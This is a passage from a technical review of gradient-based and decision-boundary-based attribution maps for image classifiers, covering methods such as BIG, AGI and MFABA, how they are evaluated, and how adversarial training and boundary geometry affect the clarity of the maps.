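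Attacks can miss closer points, and how much a second attack helps depends on the network. On CIFAR-10, adding Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced the average distance for the standard network from 0.412 to 0.120. PGD's smallest search distance there was 0.2, so it was unlikely to find points much closer than that. On ImageNet, the same addition reduced the average only from 0.549 to 0.548. Adding a third attack made no visible difference on any network. The points found may be close to the nearest that exist, or all three attacks may miss the same closer points.

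A small error in locating the boundary point can change the map substantially. For the earlier network with two ReLUs, f(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x₁ − 0.4) − 2 ReLU(x₂ − 0.6), the boundary point nearest the image (0.5, 0.5) is (0.42, 0.66). The point (0.39, 0.65) is also on the boundary and only 4% further away, but the first ReLU is off there, so the gradient with respect to x₁ is 0 instead of 1.

| Map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
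| --- | --- | --- |
| Input gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.10 | 0 |
| BSM, nearest point | 1 | −2 |
| BSM, point 4% further away | 0 | −2 |
| BIG, nearest point | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| BIG, point 4% further away | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both boundary methods detect pixel 2, which the first two maps miss completely. But with the slightly worse point, BSM no longer detects pixel 1. BIG changes less because it averages over the whole path back to the image. Wang and colleagues introduced BIG because an image usually has many pieces of boundary nearby, and BSM describes only one of them.

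### One score or a difference of scores?

Both definitions use only the original class's score. That is enough in the example above, where f is the score difference, but not when each class has its own score. In the linear two-pixel classifier, the nearest boundary point to the image (0.9, 0.2) is (0.72, 0.44). BSM gives (5, 4), the gradient of A's score, although the boundary normal is (3, −4). BIG gives contributions of 0.90 and −0.96, which add up to −0.06. The total is negative because A's score rises slightly from the image to the boundary, where B's score equals it after rising faster.

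*MFABA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem. In its example, an attack changes the scores of three classes from 0.4, 0.5 and 0.55 to 0.5, 0.65 and 0.6. The prediction moves from the third class to the second even though the third class's score has gone up. *MFABA* uses softmax probabilities instead, and the third class's probability falls from about 36% to 34%. The score difference between the two classes would be a more direct choice, since its gradient at the boundary is normal to the boundary.

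With the score difference F, BIG gives 0.54 and 0.96 in the two-pixel example, which add up to A's lead of 1.5. For any linear classifier with two classes, the formula becomes

BIG_i(x) = F(x) × w_i² / ‖w‖²

because the shortest way to the boundary is parallel to the weights, so each weight enters twice. BIG therefore divides the lead among the pixels in the same proportions as the total indices for independent pixels of +1 and −1. Every contribution is also positive when F is positive, whatever the signs of the weights.

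BIG still depends on the classifier's scores between the boundary and the image when it uses score differences. Multiplying F by the function h from the previous section changes BIG's contributions from 0.54 and 0.96 to 0.34 and 1.16, although every decision and the score difference at the image stay the same. The direction of a BSM map based on the score difference doesn't change, because that map uses only the boundary. However, BIG is less sensitive to errors in the boundary point.

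### A curved path to other classes

Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, also start from a class change, but they follow a curved path. Their method, Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), chooses another class at random and repeatedly changes the image in a direction that raises that class's probability. At each step, it multiplies the change in each pixel by the derivative of the original class's probability with respect to that pixel, and subtracts the product from that pixel's total. It stops when the network predicts the chosen class or the steps run out. In the ImageNet experiments, they summed the resulting maps for 20 random classes.

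The map for a single class can be informative on its own. When Pan and colleagues compared a koala with toilet tissue, the map highlighted only the koala's body. The tree trunk became more prominent when they compared the koala with a polecat. They suggest that the network uses the trunk because koalas live in trees and polecats don't.

Pan and colleagues argue for a curve because the shortest path should be a straight line in the network's last layer of features, which would normally be a curve in pixel space. But following the gradient in pixel space need not move the features in a straight line, because the earlier layers also affect how they move. The algorithm also uses only the sign of each derivative, so it doesn't quite follow the steepest path. Replacing the curve with a straight line produced sparser maps, but they judged this by eye.

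Wang and colleagues object that a curved path should break symmetry. A method preserves symmetry if it always gives equal attributions to two inputs that play the same role in a function and have equal values in both the image and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues had stated that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with min(x₁, x₂), which rises from 0 to 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 1). A path that raises x₁ first and x₂ second gives x₂ all the credit.

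The theorem is too strong, though. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) shows that other path methods also satisfy the definition, although its counterexample is artificial and it concludes there is no reason to abandon straight lines. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives a counterexample even to a stricter version. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proves that two interchangeable inputs get equal attributions whenever they stay equal along the whole path, even if the path is not straight.

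AGI seems to meet this condition in the ordinary case. If two pixels start out equal and affect every class's probability in the same way, their derivatives are equal, so each step changes both by the same amount.

Symmetry is a poor reason to prefer BIG to AGI, because BIG can do worse at treating interchangeable pixels alike. Suppose a classifier predicts A when min(x₁, x₂) exceeds 0.5, and the image is (1, 1). The two nearest boundary points are (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5). BIG's search returns one of them as the baseline, and BIG gives all the credit to the pixel that is darker there. This doesn't violate the symmetry axiom, because the two pixels have different baseline values, but the map still gives interchangeable pixels different scores.

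### Do the maps find the object?

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. Each came with a bounding box, a rectangle that people had drawn around the object, and they left out photographs whose box covered 80% or more of the image. They used several measures, including these:

- **Localisation:** the overlap between the box and the pixels with positive attributions, divided by the area that the two cover together.
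- **Energy:** the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the box.
- **Positive share:** the positive attribution inside the box as a share of all attribution there, ignoring signs in the total.

The table gives the results for a standard ResNet-50.

| Method | Localisation | Energy | Positive share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIG | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| BSM | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| AGI | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
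| Input gradient | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

BIG has the highest localisation and positive share, and SmoothGrad is slightly ahead on energy. BSM scores the same as the input gradient on all three measures. Wang and colleagues conclude that one piece of the boundary isn't enough to capture the relevant features. Using one class's score instead of the score difference may also have lowered BSM's results.

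The positive share rises from 0.51 for Integrated Gradients to 0.87 for BIG, which is by far the largest gain but also the least convincing. For a linear classifier with two classes, BIG based on the score difference has a positive share of 1 by construction, even if the weights are random. Something similar probably happens in a network, because an attack uses the network's gradients to choose how to move the pixels, and BIG then multiplies those movements by gradients again. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that the choice of reference point may partly explain the high values. A squared input gradient would have been a useful comparison because it is also never negative but needs no boundary search.

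Meaningless maps give a baseline for these scores. If a box covers half of the image, random noise scores about 0.33 on localisation and 0.50 on the other two measures, which is close to the results for the input gradient. A map that gives every pixel the same positive value scores 0.50, 0.50 and 1. That beats BIG's average on two of the three measures, although the comparison depends on the actual box sizes.

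The ranking also changes with the measure. In the published version of the paper, Wang and colleagues added a test that keeps only the strongest attributions and counts how often they overlap the box by more than 50%. SmoothGrad scored higher than BIG on this test for the standard network. They argue that SmoothGrad describes a smoothed classifier and may be less faithful to the original.

But that reply also shows why finding the object is an imperfect test of an explanation. If a network recognises a boat mainly by the water around it, a correct map will highlight the water and score badly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some boxes miss relevant objects or are too large. They recommend methods like Grad-CAM to readers who mainly want to locate objects, and gradient methods to those who want to check whether a network has learned irrelevant features.

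The published version also tests whether a closer boundary point helps. On the standard network, BIG scored the same with PGD alone as with all three attacks. On an adversarially trained network, dropping the other two attacks raised the average distance to the boundary point from 2.617 to 2.870, yet the energy score rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.76. So a closer boundary point doesn't seem to improve the box scores.

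A single photograph of a black dog and a white dog, which the network classified as a Labrador retriever, provides better evidence. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline highlighted the white dog, while BIG gave more weight to the black one. Removing the black dog changed the prediction to English foxhound, and removing the white dog didn't change it. This tests which parts of the image the network uses, rather than whether the map matches a box a person drew. The result would be much more persuasive if it held across a thousand photographs.

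### Other tests and faster methods

Insertion and deletion tests also avoid bounding boxes. In the deletion test, which Fel and colleagues used, a lower score is better. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds pixels in order of their rank in the map, so a higher score is better. Pan and colleagues ran both tests on 1,000 ImageNet images with two networks. On a ResNet-152, AGI had an insertion score of 0.503, compared with 0.407 for the input gradient and 0.262 for Integrated Gradients. Its deletion score of 0.060 was the worst of the three, compared with 0.056 for the input gradient and 0.030 for Integrated Gradients. Pan and colleagues consider very low deletion scores less informative, because removing pixels can act like an adversarial attack.

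Zhu and colleagues developed MFABA to compute boundary-based maps faster. It runs an attack that changes the image to increase the loss until the class changes, which typically takes 3 to 10 steps. For each step, it averages the gradients at the start and end and multiplies the average by the change in each pixel. Zhu and colleagues derive this from a second-order approximation, but the result is the trapezium rule for an integral. MFABA is fast because it reuses the gradients computed during the attack.

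The table gives their results for ResNet-50. The speeds are for ImageNet.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Images per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.147 | 0.030 | 6.8 |
| BIG | 0.291 | 0.049 | 0.37 |
| AGI | 0.370 | 0.038 | 0.28 |
| MFABA (sharp version) | 0.324 | 0.057 | 51.6 |

MFABA is about 139 times as fast as BIG. All three boundary-based methods score better than Integrated Gradients on insertion and worse on deletion, as AGI did in the earlier test. AGI also scores better than BIG on both measures here, the reverse of the result with bounding boxes. Such scores are hard to compare between papers. For example, Pan and colleagues report an insertion score of 0.537 for the input gradient on Inception-v3, while Zhu and colleagues report 0.279.

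More recent methods vary the starting point or the path. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) integrates from adversarial examples that can also mislead other networks. These examples are less likely to depend on the quirks of one network, so they may also show less about that network's own boundary. *IG2* (2024) builds its path from successive gradients.

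*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* keeps an ordinary baseline and bends the path away from steep regions. In its example with two crescent-shaped classes, the network's output is almost flat except at the boundary, so nearly all the attribution arises there. For some points, the straight line from the baseline runs mostly through the steep region, so their attributions depend on where they happen to lie. The curved path gives equally high attributions to all points far enough from the boundary.

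### Is the boundary point a sensible comparison?

The average boundary point for the standard ImageNet network was 0.548 away from its photograph. Spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, that is about a third of one brightness level per value, so the two images would look identical to a person. BIG therefore explains the difference between a photograph of a dog and an almost identical image that the network classifies as something else. Someone who asks why the network classified a photograph as a dog and not a cat probably wants a comparison with a real cat instead.

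The boundary point can be close to the photograph and still be unlike any real image, because natural photographs don't contain the faint, carefully arranged noise that an attack adds. If realistic images form a curved surface in the space of all images, the nearest class change may lie off that surface. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2023) estimated the surface with a network trained to reproduce images, and found that adversarial training with a bound on the total change made gradients align significantly better with the surface. The objection is therefore likely to be more serious for standard networks.

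Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, studied a similar problem with counterfactuals, which are small, meaningful changes that alter a prediction. They worked with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes from an image or text, and trained linear classifiers on them. They then searched for a class change within a fixed distance of each example and measured two things:

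- **Boundary distance:** the lead over the runner-up class divided by the length of its gradient, as in the linearised distance.
- **Data support:** the distance to the 20th nearest real example of the runner-up class, where a smaller distance means more support.

Some searches ended at a point classified as the new class but with few real examples of that class nearby. Boundary distance predicted fairly well whether a search would succeed, and adding data support improved the prediction. The nearest class change is therefore not always the most meaningful. In one MNIST example, a search to turn an 8 into a 3 failed until Gemou and colleagues added a reward for approaching real 3s.

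The boundary's position relative to the data also varied between models of similar accuracy. Two pretrained networks differed by about one percentage point in MNIST accuracy but by 65 points in the share of successful searches. Even retraining only the linear classifier changed that share considerably. So two similarly accurate networks can have quite different boundary maps that may both be correct.

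Applying this to pixels isn't straightforward because, as Gemou and colleagues caution, a class change among embeddings need not correspond to a meaningful change in the input. An adversarial example may even appear well supported in the embeddings of the network it fools, because its embedding has moved towards the wrong class. Measuring support with a different network might avoid this problem.

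The nearest boundary point is still the right comparison for someone who wants to know how an attack could change the prediction, or which way the boundary faces near the image. For questions about real dogs and cats, a boundary point with real images of the other class nearby would be a better starting point, even if it is further away. A black baseline wouldn't be an improvement, since a black image is no more realistic than a photograph with adversarial noise.

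## Does moving the boundary away from images make the maps clearer?

The previous sections looked for better ways to map a given network's sensitivity, but one can also change the network. People who trained networks to resist adversarial perturbations noticed that the input gradients of these networks often show the object in the photograph, whereas an ordinary network's gradient looks like static. Etmann and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation, in which the gradient resembles the image more as the decision boundary moves further from the image.

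### Alignment between image and gradient

Let g be the gradient of the predicted class's score at the image x. The alignment is

α(x) = |x₁g₁ + x₂g₂ + … + x_d g_d| / ‖g‖

This equals the length of the image vector times the absolute cosine of its angle to the gradient, so it is largest when the gradient is a multiple of the image. Etmann and colleagues also use a second version, in which g is the gradient of the score difference between the predicted class and the rival class nearest by linearised distance.

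For a linear classifier with no constant term, the second version equals the margin, because both are the absolute value of the score difference, w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, divided by ‖w‖. Moving the boundary away from an image is therefore the same as turning the gradient towards that image.

Alignment and margin are no longer equal when the score difference includes a constant. In the two-pixel example, the score difference was 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 0.4. At the image (0.9, 0.2), the alignment is 1.9/5 = 0.38 and the margin is 0.3. The gap of 0.08 is the size of the constant divided by the length of the weight vector. The first version of alignment, which uses only A's score, gives 0.83, so the choice of version matters a great deal here.

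A ReLU network has many constants, called biases, one for each unit. Etmann and colleagues prove that its score splits into an input part and a bias part:

S_c(x) = Σ x_i ∂S_c/∂x_i + Σ b_k ∂S_c/∂b_k

To see why, multiply the image and all the biases by the same positive number. Every unit stays on or off as before, and the score grows by the same factor. Differentiating with respect to that factor gives the formula. Without biases only the input part remains, and the alignment of the score difference equals the linearised distance exactly. With biases, there is only an upper bound:

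linearised distance ≤ alignment + |bias part| / ‖g‖

All three quantities come from the score difference. Using the gradient of the predicted class's score alone instead adds another error term, which grows with the angle between the two gradients.

The bound can be very loose. For the earlier network with two ReLUs, f(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x₁ − 0.4) − 2 ReLU(x₂ − 0.6), the input part at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.5 and the bias part is −0.3. The alignment is therefore 0.5 and the bound is 0.8, but the linearised distance is only 0.2. So a gradient can resemble the image even when the boundary is close.

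Another of their bounds moves the bias part into the image by shifting the image along the gradient. In the two-pixel example, the shifted image is (0.852, 0.264), where the alignment is exactly 0.3. But in a network, the gradient may differ at the shifted image, so the bound also needs an error term for that difference.

### The experiments

To vary the margin in the MNIST and ImageNet networks described earlier, Etmann and colleagues trained them to minimise

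loss + λ × ‖gradient of the loss‖²

A larger λ penalises steep gradients more and produces networks that are harder to attack. The 16 MNIST networks were trained with λ from 10 to 180,000, above which training began to break down, and the ImageNet networks with seven values from 10⁴ to 10⁷. The study compared each network's median alignment with its median margin, which was estimated using three attacks and the linearised distance.

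On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median margin, apparently more than proportionally. On MNIST, it rose at first and then levelled off.

Comparing individual images within a network gave different results for the two datasets. In an MNIST network, images with a larger linearised distance also tended to have a higher alignment, but none of the trained ImageNet networks showed a visible correlation. The sign of the sum in the alignment formula helps explain how the median alignment could still rise on ImageNet. The signed values there had a median near zero, so about half of the gradients pointed towards the image and half away from it. Stronger penalties spread these values further from zero on both sides. The theory therefore predicts which ImageNet network will have the clearer maps, but a clear map of one photograph doesn't indicate how far that photograph is from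 the boundary.

Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the bias part. In the ImageNet networks, the median input part rose from about 40% of the median score difference to almost 100% as the penalty increased, so these networks became more like the linear example. (Their text gives these figures for MNIST, but their graph shows them for ImageNet.) On MNIST, the input part made up most of the score difference from the start. It fell below half when the median linearised distance reached about 2.4, and the alignment levelled off at around the same point.

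This is good evidence that margins and alignment rise together under a gradient penalty, but weaker evidence that larger margins cause the better alignment. On ImageNet, the penalty changed both the distance to the boundary and how linear the network was. Etmann and colleagues also tried only this one way of making networks robust.

Alignment is also an imperfect measure of clarity. It depends on how the image is encoded as numbers, so adding a constant to every pixel value can change it. A gradient that perfectly reproduced an irrelevant background would score well.

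The alignment can rise even if the boundary doesn't move. Multiplying a score difference F by a positive function leaves every decision unchanged. In the two-pixel example, multiplying F by exp(5‖z‖²), where z is the image, changes the gradient's direction at (0.9, 0.2) from (3, −4) to (16.5, −1). The alignment rises from 0.38 to 0.89, close to its maximum of 0.92, while the margin stays at 0.3. Ordinary training may never produce such a function, but the example shows that a gradient can look like the image without the boundary being far away.

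*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) studies the extreme case, where the gradient of every class's score at a training image is a multiple of that image. It proves that such a classifier has the largest possible linearised distance when the constant part of the score difference is limited relative to its gradient. This fits the formulas above, because the alignment can't exceed the length of the image and reaches it only when the gradient and the image are parallel.

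They compare such a classifier to a matched filter, which detects a radar signal by multiplying the input by a copy of the signal. In their experiments, alignment fell when they trained on more strongly altered copies of MNIST digits, and rose with the capacity of networks trained on CIFAR-10. This suggests that a map may look clear only because the network matches inputs to templates. If a network used each training image as its own template, its gradients would look just like the photographs, background included, and wouldn't show which parts identify the object.

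### Do robust networks use different features?

A second explanation is that standard networks have noisy-looking maps because they respond to patterns that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish:

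- **Useful features**, which are correlated with the label, so that the average of y × f(x) is positive.
- **Robust features**, for which this average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image.

Standard training rewards any useful feature, robust or not. Adversarial training penalises features that an attacker can reverse.

We can work out how this changes a map for two Gaussian classes, a case that Ilyas and colleagues also analyse. Suppose the average images of classes A and B are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), measured from mid-grey. Within each class, the standard deviation is 1 for the first pixel and 0.05 for the second. The most accurate classifier weights each pixel by its class A mean divided by its variance, so the weights are (1, 40).

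| | Weights (1, 40) | Weights (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 98.7% | 84% |
| Margin of the average A image | 0.125 | 1 |
| Angle between the gradient and the line joining the two average images | 83° | 6° |

The second classifier's boundary is farther from the images, and its map shows the pixel where the classes differ most visibly. But this classifier is less accurate and doesn't use the more reliable pixel. The first classifier's map is no less correct.

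Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by making a dataset of robust features. For each original image, they took an unrelated image and changed it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the original. Standard training on the changed images produced a network with good accuracy on both ordinary and attacked test images. When they used a standard network to make the dataset instead, the network trained on it had good accuracy on ordinary images but almost no resistance to attacks.

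In a second experiment, they altered each image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class, and then labelled it with that class. To a person, nearly every image now looked mislabelled. Yet a network trained on these images did well on the original, correctly labelled test images, so the small patterns that attacks exploit contain real information about the classes.

If this is why the maps are noisy, a clearer map isn't a better picture of the same network. Ilyas and colleagues similarly think that explanation methods favouring smooth or natural-looking maps hide features that standard networks use.

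Later work disputes what these features are, but not that networks can learn from them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that truly useful features should be enough for a network to learn good general representations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples don't use such features and come from blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility. Noise in a standard network's map could therefore be a mixture of real information and accidents of training.

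### Robustness to unrealistic changes

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a third explanation. They divide the gradient into a part along the curved surface of realistic images and a part perpendicular to it. They claim that robust training mostly removes the perpendicular part.

They prove that, for very small random noise, two ratios are equal:

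(mean squared change in output from noise perpendicular to the surface) / (mean squared change from all noise) = ‖perpendicular part of gradient‖² / ‖gradient‖²

For small noise the output is nearly linear, so each mean squared change is about the noise variance times the squared length of the corresponding part of the gradient. The theorem, that gradients lie along the surface when the network ignores changes away from it, is therefore close to a restatement of its assumption. It doesn't explain why training would produce such a network.

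Srinivas and colleagues argue informally that training with a gradient penalty should shrink the perpendicular part of the gradient first. The penalty applies equally to both parts, but the training images differ along the surface, so shrinking the part along it makes the classes harder to tell apart. Shrinking the perpendicular part doesn't have this effect. The penalty should therefore harm accuracy only when it becomes strong enough to shrink the part along the surface too.

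They checked this with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using several kinds of robust training at many strengths. They estimated the surface much as Bordt and colleagues did, with a network that reproduces images. To measure clarity, they compared each gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change the image to make it more typical. They made this comparison with a measure of visual similarity that agrees well with human judgements.

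With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to changes away from the surface than along it. Stronger training reduced sensitivity to changes away from the surface and left sensitivity to changes along it roughly constant. With even stronger training, both fell and accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients became clearer up to an intermediate strength, then less clear. The same decline appeared with excessive training on a 64 × 64 pixel version of ImageNet.

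So more robustness doesn't always mean clearer maps, which is hard to explain by distance to the boundary alone. The rise and fall supports the third explanation better than the theorem does, because the informal argument predicted where accuracy would suffer. Srinivas and colleagues say that they have no rigorous explanation of why robust training favours the perpendicular part, and that the diffusion model is only a stand-in for the best possible classifier. That model also reflects what makes an image typical, which can include a background unrelated to the class.

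In a small experiment on the background, they added the letter "A" to MNIST images as a distraction and then put noise on either the digit or the letter. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the relative difference was much larger for the adversarially trained network.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) still cites this account as a reason to build counterfactuals with adversarially trained networks.

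### Do gradients highlight the pixels that matter?

All three explanations concern maps that look good, which isn't the same as highlighting the pixels that distinguish the classes. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this directly:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient.
2. Make one dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
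3. Train a new network on each dataset and subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's.

A positive result means the highly ranked pixels are more useful. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was negative whenever k was below 40%, so pixels with small gradients distinguished the classes better than pixels with large ones. For adversarially trained ResNets, the result was positive and grew with the size of the changes used in training. Rankings from standard small fully connected networks did well on photographs of house numbers, but no better than random rankings on pictures of clothing.

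One weakness of this test is that a retrained network can learn from the positions of the deleted pixels as well as from the pixels that remain. If the deleted pixels trace the outline of a dog, the network may still recognise the dog.

Shah and colleagues avoided this problem with a dataset where they knew which part of each image mattered. Each image had two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class, and the other contained a fixed pattern with no information. Both standard and adversarially trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern hardly ever changed a prediction. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

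Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the map of one image highlights places where the digit appears in other images. When they always put the digit at the top, the standard networks' maps highlighted only the digit. They also proved that leakage can occur in an idealised network with one very wide hidden layer. In their simplified data, each example's signal is in one of several blocks, and an optimal classifier can have an equally large gradient in all of them.

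A version with ten inputs shows how robustness can remove the leakage. One of the first five inputs is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and all the others are 0. The simplest classifier adds up the first five inputs. Its gradient is 1 for each of them, wherever the signal is. But an attacker who can change every input by 0.35 can shift the sum by 1.75 and reverse the decision. A more robust classifier ignores small values:

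f(x) = Σ [ReLU(x_i − 0.35) − ReLU(−x_i − 0.35)], summed over the first five inputs

The same attack now leaves a score of 0.3 with the correct sign. The gradient is 1 for the input with the signal and 0 for all the others. The distance to the nearest point with a score of zero has also grown from 0.45 to 0.65. In this case, moving the boundary away does make the map clearer, because the network must stop responding to small changes in places that are currently empty.

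The standard network's map still shows sensitivity correctly, because the simple sum does respond to small changes in the empty inputs. The map is misleading only for someone who wants to know which inputs contributed to the prediction.

### How far away is the boundary in other directions?

So far, the distance to the boundary has meant the shortest distance in any direction. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured the distance separately in different directions by restricting the changes an attack could make. They first trained a network on artificial data with 100 dimensions, where the classes differed in just one. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 in that direction and 12.4 when the attack could use any combination of the other 99.

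Changes to an image range in frequency from broad gradations of brightness (low) to fine speckle (high). On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close for low-frequency changes and far away for high-frequency ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then changed the data to test whether the pattern of distances came from the images or from the networks. When they swapped the low and high frequencies in every MNIST and ImageNet image and trained new networks, the pattern largely swapped too. When they removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10, the trained network's boundary moved far away in those directions, though accuracy on the original images fell by only about three percentage points. A network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 classified only 27% of the filtered images correctly. They conclude that networks build boundaries only in directions where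 they find information about the classes. Because they manipulated the data directly, this is stronger evidence than a correlation.

Adversarial training increased the distance to the boundary most for high-frequency changes, even though its changes to the CIFAR-10 training images were almost entirely low-frequency. A small shift of the training images can thus make a network insensitive to changes in directions quite different from the shift itself. This may partly explain the clearer maps, since a network insensitive to fine speckle in its input should have less speckle in its gradients, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

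### One boundary, many short routes

Pictures of the boundary around a single image can look very different depending on the slice. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) shows slices through the same network in which the boundary is strongly curved, flat or very far away. In a slice along two random directions, it is typically very far away.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched more systematically. For each image, they looked for the smallest change that alters the class, then for up to 49 more, each the smallest that is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. They also tested random combinations of these directions. The main experiment used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that all the networks had classified correctly.

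The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks after a change of a given length in the first or tenth direction.

| Length of the change | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
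| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

Adversarial training moved the boundary much further away in both the first and the tenth direction. But in both networks, the boundary is only moderately further away in the tenth direction than in the first, typically less than twice as far by rough interpolation. Paiton and colleagues found that the distance kept growing slowly and smoothly up to the fiftieth direction, and that the boundary was usually also close in between these directions.

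If the boundary were a single plane and the first change were the shortest route to it, no perpendicular change would ever reach it. The search could have missed the shortest route, but even then, ten perpendicular changes of length 0.25 could all reach the same plane only if it were within 0.25/√10, or about 0.08, of the image. In the standard network, a change of 0.25 in the tenth direction altered the class of most images, but a change of 0.1 in the first direction altered the class of fewer than half. So for many images, either the boundary bends or has several pieces nearby, or the search missed much closer points on it.

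Paiton and colleagues also measured how strongly the boundary bends. Let F be the score difference, H the matrix of its second derivatives and v a direction of length 1 along the boundary. The curvature in that direction has the size

|vᵀHv| / ‖∇F‖

For a sphere of radius r this gives 1/r. Multiplying F by a positive function doesn't change the result, since the function cancels at every boundary point. So the result doesn't shrink when the gradients merely become shorter, as the gradient-to-normal gap does.

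They found that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter, and that the training method matters more than the architecture or the accuracy. In both kinds of network, the boundary at each point curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. The normal changes less from point to point on a flatter boundary, so a small error in finding the nearest point should distort a boundary map less. Even with a flatter boundary, the gradient may still change between the image and the boundary.

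Paiton and colleagues say that earlier curvature formulas were wrong, but the problem with one of them is minor. In their test on spheres, its average error is exactly what one extra zero in the list of curvatures would cause. The formula is correct except that it includes the direction perpendicular to the boundary, where it returns zero.

The measurements have several limitations. The search is greedy and approximate, so every distance is an upper bound. Each CIFAR-10 network came from a single training run, although five runs on MNIST gave similar results. Paiton and colleagues discarded random combinations that led to impossible pixel values, keeping at least 40% for the standard network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. The curvature results come from only 50 images with ten directions each. They also come from networks with smooth units in place of ReLUs, because the boundaries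 of ReLU networks have kinks instead of measurable curvature. On MNIST, the researchers used 500 images, but the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of them.

The many short routes to another class suggest a problem for boundary maps, including BIG, though this is an inference that Paiton and colleagues don't discuss. A boundary map uses the normal at one boundary point, or the path to it, and that point ends only one of these routes. A second route can be almost as short but change the pixels in an entirely different pattern. The normals at the two end points may have something in common, because the normal at the second can have a component along the first route. But there is no reason to expect the two maps to look alike.

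Adversarial training doesn't seem to solve this, since the typical distance grows at a similar rate from the first direction to the tenth in both networks. It may even add to the variety, because the short routes in the adversarially trained ResNet-50 led to a more even mix of other classes for eight of the ten original classes, though this was true of only six in a larger network. Repeating the search perpendicular to the first result and comparing the two maps can show how much a boundary map depends on the chosen route.

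## How does the pixel map change when a network overfits?

Adversarial training changes a network's sensitivity map by changing the training images, but the map also changes with the network's size when the images stay the same. Demyanenko and colleagues measured the Boolean mean dimension (BMD), which is the average number of pixels that interact when every pixel is a random +1 or −1. Their networks ranged from too small to fit the training data to far larger than necessary. The BMD peaked near the interpolation threshold, where heatmaps of the total indices that make up the BMD also showed more pixels with large values.

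### A network simple enough to solve

They begin with the random feature model, the kind of network with a random, fixed first layer in which Belkin and colleagues had found double descent. It has D pixels and N hidden units, and it learns from P training images. Each hidden unit adds up the pixels with random weights F_ki that never change, and then applies an activation function σ. Training adjusts only the output weights w_i:

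f(x) = (1/√N) Σ w_i σ(z_i), where z_i = (1/√D) Σ F_ki x_k

The labels come from a linear classifier, the "teacher", which the network is trained to imitate. Training minimises the loss plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared output weights. This extra term is called regularisation, and a larger λ keeps the weights smaller.

Demyanenko and colleagues let N, D and P grow to infinity in fixed proportions. The replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials, then gives the typical properties of the trained weights. For an odd activation function, meaning that σ(−z) = −σ(z), the result is

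BMD = 1 + (A − B) × q / Q

where

- A is the average of σ′(z)², the squared slope of the activation function, when z is a standard normal variable
- B is the average of σ(z)² for the same z
- q is the average squared output weight
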